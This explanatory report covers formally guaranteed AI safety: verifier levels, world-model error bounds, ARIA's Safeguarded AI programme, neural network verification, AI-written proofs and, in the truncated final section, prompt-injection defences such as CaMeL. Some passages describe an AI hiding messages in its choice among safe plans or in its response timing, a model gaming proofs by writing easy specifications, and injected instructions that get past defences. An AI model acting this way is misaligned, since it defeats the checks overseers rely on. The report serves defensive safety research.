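| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
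| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models from science | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal rules in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
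| 5 | None; the system is safe in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
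| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues require at least Level 8 on the verifier scale for a strong guarantee. Below that level, a verifier gives either no probability of failure or one that becomes reliable only with unlimited computation. The tests that AI companies run before a release therefore fall well short of Level 8. On the other two scales, the researchers sort approaches into those that qualify, those that might qualify depending on the details, and those that do not.

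One system can have parts at different levels. In the town example, the equation for the line follows from physics, while the range for demand comes from records that an expert could audit. The 50-megawatt limit is a Level 3 specification, the kind control engineers routinely write. Where nobody can write a world model by hand, a predictor such as Scientist AI might learn one from data. Dalrymple and colleagues rate an early version of this approach Level 2, or Level 4 if the learned model passes further checks.

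### When the world model is wrong

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues work out how much a proof is worth if the world model might be wrong. Suppose the proof covers *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The proof applies whenever the model is right at all *n* steps, so

P(safe for *n* steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the town, with one decision a minute. A thousand steps then take just under 17 hours.

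| Chance of model error per step (ε) | 1,000 steps | One year (525,600 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 59% |
| 0.000000001 | 99.9999% | 99.95% |

A world model that is right 99.9 percent of the time can guarantee only a 37 percent chance of safety over a period of less than a day. These figures are minimums, because the model can be wrong without anything bad happening. But in the formula, ε is the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the minimum falls to 1 − *n*ε, which is zero for an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps.

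The proof doesn't provide ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence. Showing by observation alone that ε is below one in a million, with 95 percent confidence, takes about three million steps without an error, or nearly six years at one step a minute. Knowledge of physics can reduce the time needed. But an error rate measured while people ran the grid could be too low once the AI runs it, because a search through many plans tends to find a world model's mistakes, as it does a guardrail's.

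### Cautious models, monitors and backups

One way to reduce ε is to use a less specific world model, as Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post from early 2025. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can really happen, and usually for more.

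The same method can deal with people, whose behavior no readable model predicts well. The world model lists everything they might do, and the verifier accepts only a proof that covers the whole list. For example, the town's model assumes only that total demand stays below 100 megawatts, without predicting when anyone will switch on a kettle.

A cautious model also rules out some safe actions. If the engineers raise the upper limit on demand to 110 megawatts, the model is less likely to be wrong. But the plant then has to run at 60 megawatts to keep the line within its limit, and the AI can't save any fuel. At 115 megawatts, even the current output would fail the check.

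A run-time monitor provides some protection if the model is wrong. It compares readings from the real system with the model, and if demand passes 100 megawatts, it takes control away from the AI. Something else then has to run the grid, because leaving a grid or a moving car without a controller would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

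Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which builds the whole safety argument around the backup. The verifier checks that after the AI's next action, the backup could still keep the system safe indefinitely, rather than checking that the AI itself will. Suppose the line now carries 44 megawatts, demand can rise by at most 2 megawatts a minute, and the backup is a simple program that raises the plant's output by 3 megawatts a minute. If the AI cuts the plant's output by another 3 megawatts, the line could be carrying 49 a minute later. From there the backup would lower the load by at least 1 megawatt a minute, so the action passes. A cut of 5 megawatts could bring the load to 51, so it fails.

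The verifier only has to check a step or two ahead, which makes the proofs much shorter. The engineers must verify the backup thoroughly, including that the plant has enough spare capacity, but they only do this once, and the backup is a simple program.

### Objections and replies

Ammann's post responds in particular to Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and to a critical talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library.

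Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs in the program, but not a short circuit, a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software. Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

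Ammann accepts that a guarantee applies only to the world model, but argues that cautious models can be accurate without being exact. Ammann adds that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down for others to challenge. As an example of a good simplification, Ammann cites the simulation used to train a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. It represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody has certified how large the simulation's errors can be, so the robot is stronger evidence that simplified models can be useful than that their accuracy can be guaranteed.

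The two sides therefore agree about what a proof covers, but disagree about whether a model can be both cautious enough to trust and precise enough to allow useful actions. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, called the claim that it can "risible". The answer probably depends on what is being modelled. The load on a power line can be calculated from well-understood physics, but nobody knows how to work out the limits of what a persuasive message might lead its readers to do.

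Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models are possible. An AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and a world predictable enough for that should be predictable enough to model well. This argument is weaker than it seems because the AI needs only one route to success and can adjust its plan along the way, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be stored in its weights in a form nobody can audit.

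Dickson also objects that proofs about the physical world need impossibly detailed data. Dickson's example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson thinks such a proof would require simulating whole human bodies, each with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

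Ammann replies that a cautious check could be much simpler. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. The check would compare each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, and model only a tiny patch of membrane. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells as well. Ammann says even this is too hard at present. It also would not cover another danger Dickson mentions, which is someone inserting DNA directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

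Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested in the comments that the machine should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. That seems feasible, but the proof would then show only that a sequence is on the approved list, and the board would have to judge whether it is harmless. In this example, the critics were right about the ambitious claim, and its defenders now make a smaller claim that is still useful.

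Defining harm is harder still. Dickson asks how anyone could specify that a chatbot never misinforms people, when a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann replies that engineers don't need a complete definition of harm. They can specify which states a particular system must stay out of, such as an overloaded line. Ammann concedes that this approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. So the two broadly agree that formal specifications suit machines with measurable limits but not general assistants. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the requirements, but nobody who replied gave an estimate.

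Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it could help with models and specifications, and so far this looks right. AI now proves difficult theorems. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates requirements from ordinary language into formal language, the results usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a mistranslation would give false assurance.

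An AI could also hide information in a plan that passes every check. If 1,024 different schedules for the gas plant are all safe, the AI can convey ten bits through its choice of schedule, perhaps to another AI or to a person it wants to influence. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, for example that it is the cheapest safe schedule. The AI could then only give that schedule or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, but answers can be long because the AI has no choice about their content. However, a commenter pointed out that the AI might still signal through how long it takes to answer. Many useful tasks, such as writing a report, also have no single correct solution.

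Dickson objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann partly accepts this but says short guarantees are enough if the system can always return to a safe state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* supports both of them. Run-time monitoring was the only approach in the survey that developers had demonstrably used in real products, and its guarantees covered one step or a few. Ammann's answer works for the town's electricity, because an overload shows up within minutes and the backup controller can correct it. It doesn't work where harm appears late or can't be undone, as with a released virus or a leaked document.

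Two other objections led to more agreement. Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can prove anything useful about the weights of a large model. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI requires proofs about the AI's outputs and their effects, not about its weights. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes and not a slightly different one with a hidden flaw. Ammann suggests cryptographically attaching the proof to the machine, which also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with. Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme still lists this as an open challenge.

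The most difficult objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann's post does limit the method to AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover new physics by computation alone, and describes it as better suited to power grids and supply chains than to conversation. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together make society much harder to attack and give rival countries guarantees they could check without trusting each other. These are real benefits, but they don't make a general-purpose AI safe.

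Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already paying for projects that would test the approach.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research agency, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would help build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

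The programme had three parts. Researchers would create a common language and software for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the second part and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary AI companies would probably soon produce the abilities that the money was meant to pay for. He had already told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, and the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't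 just stop.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, but projects already under way could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to a false assumption in the original plan, which was to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might keep high-risk models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that they had not. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

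In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme will now concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because AI has advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, so Ammann wants AI to produce proofs along with the code.

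The US defence research agency DARPA set a good precedent with its HACMS programme, which showed that software with formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The proofs took an enormous amount of skilled work, but AI could now greatly reduce it. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their connections once ran over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

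A gatekeeper restrains the AI behind it, but works only if whoever runs the AI agrees to use one. A verified firewall protects a power station from any attacker, including an AI whose developer has no interest in gatekeepers. That makes it a sensible choice if agreement is unlikely, but the AI remains free to do harm in any way the firewall doesn't block.

Ammann still aims for certified control of physical systems. The new thesis describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup that together provide a guarantee, and it lists energy and transport among the later applications. For controllers that contain neural networks, the plan is to use neural certificates. In the simplest case, an AI learns a formula for a quantity, similar to stored energy, that falls at every step until the system settles into a safe state. Finding such a formula is hard, but checking that the quantity always falls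 is much easier.

### What the funded projects have produced

The projects have so far produced theory, prototypes and preparatory work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, most of them at universities. They are meant to contribute to a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. At least seven of them had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Ammann compares this work to the relational model of 1970, which underlies the database language SQL and much of modern data storage. If the comparison is right, the work's value will depend on what other people build with it, and the programme ends in 2027.

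In one of the applied projects, a team led by the start-up HASH is studying the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its supply chains and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test such systems.

SAGEflex, a project at Oxford, comes closest to the example of the town. Britain will soon have millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that could help balance the grid by changing when they draw power. There will be too many for a central controller to direct. Reinforcement learning could coordinate them, but grid operators won't adopt it without safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026: GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates many devices while taking account of the network's limits,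 and a demonstration that AI data centres could help keep the grid's frequency steady by quickly adjusting the power their chips use. Both results are about control, and neither is described as having a proof that a gatekeeper has checked. Making the software work with a gatekeeper is one of the project's stated objectives.

So Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has not yet been met. The next attempt will be in cybersecurity. In the current version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system. The attackers can look for weaknesses outside the stated assumptions, so they will test how well those assumptions match reality as well as whether the proofs are correct. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of its first call for these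 projects.

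## How much of an AI system can be formally verified?

ARIA's next projects will have to deliver machine-checked proofs about software. But software is only one part of an AI system, and some parts are much easier to prove things about than others. Suppose a bank uses a language model to maintain its payment system. Someone might try to prove a statement about:

- the ordinary software around the model, such as "no payment above £10,000 leaves without a person's approval";
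- the neural network, such as "the model never proposes a payment to an account on the sanctions list";
- a single output, such as "the function the model has just written never charges a customer twice".

Specialists have proved statements about ordinary software for decades, though at great expense. Proofs about individual outputs became much cheaper in 2026, but proofs about neural networks still cover only small networks and simple properties.

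### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property that concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Such properties include almost anything people want to know about programs.

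*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to dangerous AI. A checker that could tell whether any given program will harm people could also solve Turing's halting problem. To learn whether a harmless program ever finishes, someone could write a new program that runs it to the end and then opens a dam. The new program does harm only if that happens, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original finishes. Since the halting problem can't be solved for all programs, no such checker can exist. The paper concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

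Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a related result about AI systems that answer questions. They use three familiar words in strict senses:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim. It answers each question correctly or says "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
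- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can be all three. To see why, call the system A and ask it whether various programs always finish. One of these programs, G, contains a copy of A and works as follows:

1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers "yes", run forever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

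If A answers "yes", G runs forever, and if A answers "no", G stops. Both answers are false, so a safe system has to say "don't know", and G then stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument, which gives them a short proof that G always stops. A can never answer "yes" and remain safe, so it is not an AGI by this definition.

This simple version assumes that A always replies and never behaves randomly, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the theorem without those assumptions. Training a new system to handle G doesn't help, because someone can build another such program around the new system. Setting a time limit doesn't help either. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish within *T* steps, but A can't confirm this without running for almost *T* steps itself. Panigrahy and Sharan found a similar limitation for systems that give probabilities,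 even if those probabilities may be wrong by up to 25 percentage points.

The definition of AGI makes the theorem sound more alarming than it is, because a system that solved every problem in science and engineering but failed on G would not count as AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that safe, trusted systems could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. A second AI that trusted A could also give the right answer about G, since the theorem shows only that A itself cannot.

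These results rule out a universal checker, but people can still design programs that can be checked. A loop that subtracts 1 from a positive whole number until it reaches zero obviously finishes, and programmers can write many useful programs using only loops with a similar countdown. A gatekeeper can also reject any program that comes without a valid proof. It would reject G and the program that might open the dam, without having to work out what either would do. It would also reject some harmless programs, so its practical value depends on how many useful programs people can write with proofs.

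### A verified kernel and a helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code follow a mathematical specification. Among other things, this means that no request from another program can crash the kernel or make it write outside its own memory. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 20 person-years.

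The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and, at first, that the compiler did too. Researchers later proved that seL4 can keep programs from reading each other's data, but that second proof does not cover what one program can infer from how long another takes.

In DARPA's HACMS programme, Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, ran the seL4 kernel. Expert attackers started with control of the camera software, which real attackers would have had to gain themselves, but in six weeks they could not get from there to the flight controls. The engineers had verified only critical parts of the software and used the kernel to separate them from the rest.

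An AI agent could run on seL4, as the camera software did. The proof about seL4 covers any program, including a neural network with bad values, because it concerns what the kernel allows. Nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful, a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved unsolvable. The bank only needs to know that its model can't reach the memory where the database password is stored.

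However, a verified kernel can't prevent a program from misusing the access it has. If the bank lets the model send payments below £10,000 by itself, the kernel will not stop it from sending £9,000 to a thief. More specific rules have to go in the scaffold. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes tools that check an agent's possible workflows before it starts, and monitors that take only milliseconds to check each rule while the agent runs.

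### Pushing an interval through a network

A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass through it. Verifying it is still hard because a proof has to cover every input in some range, and there are usually far too many to test individually.

Consider a tiny network that slows a car when it drifts out of its lane. The input *x* is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, with negative numbers to the left. Two neurons, *a* and *b*, process the input, and the output is the reduction in speed in km/h:

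*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

reduction = 10*a* + 10*b*

Many real networks also use this operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is known as ReLU. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the car never slows by more than 15 km/h while it is within a metre of the centre. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each stage:

1. The input *x* is between −1 and 1.
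2. So *a* is between 0 and 1, and so is *b*.
3. The reduction is therefore between 0 and 20.

Since 20 is more than 15, the method can't confirm the property. But the largest possible reduction is really 10. The method allowed for *a* and *b* both being 1, which would require the car to be on both sides of the lane at once.

The engineers can fix this by splitting the input range at zero. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is zero and the reduction is between 0 and 10. If *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is zero and the reduction is again between 0 and 10. These two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many positions of the car.

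In larger networks the ranges can become useless. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced a more careful method with simple ranges for some of the intermediate steps. In networks for recognising handwritten digits, this moved the calculated limits by up to about 6 when the network had four layers and by up to about 790 when it had six.

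The more careful method, CROWN, expresses the limits on the output as formulas in the original input, so the limits reflect that *a* and *b* depend on the same *x*. Verifiers combine such formulas with splitting, which treats a neuron being active and being zero as separate cases. If 40 neurons could each be in either state, there may be 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion. Verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so every known method that always gets an answer can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

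Memory also limits how much can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the verifier needs several times that for its formulas. They nearly halved the peak memory per processor by dividing the work between two, but this doesn't change how fast the number of cases grows.

### How large a network can researchers verify?

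Researchers have held an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July. The table shows some of the networks and the properties that the tools tried to prove or disprove.

| What the network does | Number of weights | Property |
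|---|---|---|
| Certifies that a controller is safe, in nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within safe limits from every certified state |
| Classifies sentences that people might write to a chatbot | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region containing reworded versions |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over a range of positions and speeds |
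| Recognises objects, using a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same after a tiny change to every pixel |
| Recognises objects, using an older design called VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same after changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is impressive, particularly since the aircraft problems once took up to several days each and now have a limit of about two minutes. But people choose the problems partly to suit the tools. For example, one group replaced a tree of small database networks with a single network because verifiers had trouble with the tree.

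The transformers are the most relevant networks in the table, because language models are transformers too. Both are deliberately small, with two or three layers, and neither recognises more than 63 percent of its test images. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights, more than two million times as many as the larger of these transformers. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), all existing verifiers are practical only for networks far smaller than any modern foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build other systems.

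Researchers have applied formal verification to small language models for some narrow questions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove that findings about how a model processes one input also hold for a set of similar inputs. Its method works on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such a proof can make an explanation of part of a model more reliable, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are safe.

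Another option is to attach a small network to a large one and verify only the small one, as *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* proposes. The sentence classifier in the competition has a similar structure. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. A verifier can prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class. But a new rewording might fall outside the box, because nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

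Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them less accurate. The competition included image classifiers that Kaulen had trained this way. One of them labelled 84 percent of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66 percent would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to 2/255 in the brightness of each pixel. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Ordinary networks label well over 95 percent of the same images correctly.

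Verifiers can make mistakes as well. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. When a tool reports that a property holds, it does not yet have to provide a proof that a small independent program can check, so a mistake can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network.

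### AI has made proofs much cheaper

An AI's output can be easier to verify than the network that produced it. A short program may have a short proof, even if it came from a network with a trillion weights. To find the proof, someone usually needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats. For example, suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one at a time. After *i* steps, the invariant is

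total = *i*(*i* + 1)/2.

The statement is true at the start, when both sides are zero. The next step adds *i* + 1, which gives (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so the statement remains true. After *n* steps the total must be *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

For large programs, people had to find thousands of such intermediate statements. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that language models are well suited to this work because they are good at suggesting plausible invariants and proofs. Wrong suggestions don't matter much, since the checking software rejects them. According to the paper, the models' ability to write formal proofs jumped in late 2025.

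Results in mathematics show how far AI's ability to write formal proofs has come. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one, usually with a program such as Lean. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote all its proofs in Lean. By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing formal proofs of much larger results.

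On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard methods do. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof came with a certificate for Lean, but apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

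People can still rely on the proof because Lean has checked it, which is how a gatekeeper is meant to work. However, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that only about a third of the results in the release had formal proofs. For the others, people still have to follow the argument or wait for an AI to formalise it.

Formalising existing mathematics has also become much faster. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic announced in early September that AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and says this exposed 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Later in November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized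 Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

By comparison, seL4 needed 20 person-years for a proof of about 200,000 lines. Lines of proof are a crude measure, since AI may write many more than people would. Thirty hours of work by many agents can also be expensive, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* warns that the benefits go only to people with access to the best models and the money for a lot of computing. Still, few organisations could afford to employ proof specialists for years, so AI could make formal proofs practical for much more software.

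The evidence about programs is older and less dramatic. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose software fills in much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Most of the tasks were short functions, and the models predate the jump in late 2025. Current models would probably do much better, but success on short functions doesn't show that an AI could verify a whole payment system.

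AI can also write the verification tools. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to create Vibecheck in two months. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. It came a close second to α,β-CROWN, ahead of some tools that specialists had spent years developing.

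### Code and hardware that need a proof to run

If proofs are easy to produce, a computer could require one for every program it runs. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. In one of their examples, someone wants to add a small program to the core of an operating system to sort network traffic. They supply the program with a proof that it uses only the memory it is allowed to use. The computer checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed, even if it comes from an untrusted source.

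Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), want to apply this to advanced AI and to the hardware it runs on. In the bank's case, it might work as follows:

1. The bank writes a formal rule that all payment software must meet.
2. The AI writes a new function and a proof that it meets the rule.
3. A chip checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the chip runs the function. Otherwise it refuses.

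Engineers would prove the chip's design correct, and sensors could erase its cryptographic keys if someone tried to open it. Such chips could also enforce other limits, such as running an AI only in an approved location or until a certain date. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this approach could control even a superintelligence, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false statement.

That argument is sound for the proof, provided the checker works correctly. But an AI might still get around the assumptions, for example through a physical effect that the chip's designers left out of their description. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, instead proposes physical hardware limits that hold regardless of what the software does. Such a limit could, for example, cap an AI's power supply without anyone having to check a proof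 about its code.

Nobody can currently prove much about a large language model, so a chip that requires proofs either could not run one or would have to accept a proof of something much weaker than safety. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using neural networks to discover methods, then extracting those methods as ordinary programs that people can verify. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small networks that had learned simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their software turned the network into a working program for 32 of 62 tasks. Nobody knows whether most of what a large language model can do has a readable program behind it, and some skills, such as writing a polite letter, may not.

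Proof-carrying code also works better for protecting the computer that runs a program than for protecting everyone else. If a bank runs a program, a proof can show that the program never leaks the bank's passwords, because the bank knows where they are. Proving that the program will never crash another company's server would require a description of that server, including faults its owner hasn't discovered, because an ordinary, correctly written request can trigger such a fault.

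### Proving the right statement

Even if proofs become easier to produce, they may not prove what people need. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that each number in the result be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same numbers as the original list.

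A statement can also be true for a reason that makes it useless. "Whenever the alarm and the reset button are on together, the valve closes" is true of a machine in which the two can never be on together, even if its valve is stuck open. Engineers call such a property vacuous. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) lists vacuous properties, along with incomplete and ambiguous specifications, among the problems that make it hard to verify computer chips. Chips have exact designs, so they should be among the easier things to specify.

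AI could make this problem worse. If developers reward a model for producing programs with valid proofs and also let it write the specifications, the model can earn the reward by choosing statements that are easy to prove. A proof checker would not detect this form of reward hacking, because every proof would be valid. Someone other than the model that writes the program therefore has to decide what must be proved about the program.

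Proofs that take little effort to produce can help people find weak specifications. A second AI could search for absurd programs that meet the specification, and it would soon find the one that returns an empty list. But someone still has to recognise that a program is absurd, which is easy with an empty list and much harder with a payment system that mishandles one unusual kind of refund.

For this reason, success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how soon verified software will be common. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the statement it proves is short: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on that statement centuries ago. The specification that Klein and colleagues wrote for seL4 has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code it describes, and people had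 to decide what each part should require. Even "never charges a customer twice" can be unclear. If a customer places two identical orders a minute apart, someone at the bank has to decide whether the second is a mistake.

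## What do built-in limits cost today's AI agents?

A company can enforce a limit on an AI agent without proving anything about the software the agent writes. The scaffold checks each action against a set of permissions and blocks any action they forbid. This usually makes the agent less useful. Researchers have measured both the protection and the loss of usefulness for one threat in particular, prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and an agent that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user.

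The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models still don't reliably separate the two. Developers train models to ignore hidden instructions, and they use other models to look for them. Both help, but a 2025 study cited in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) got past more than a dozen such defences. Other designs assume that hidden text will sometimes fool a model, and limit what a fooled model can do.

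### One request to email a document

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user writes, "Send Anna the report she asked for at our last meeting. Her address is in the meeting notes." CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and the name of the report, fetches the report and sends it.
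2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the contents of the notes hidden from the planning model.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns an address and a file name. It can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "everyone who receives a document must have permission to read it".

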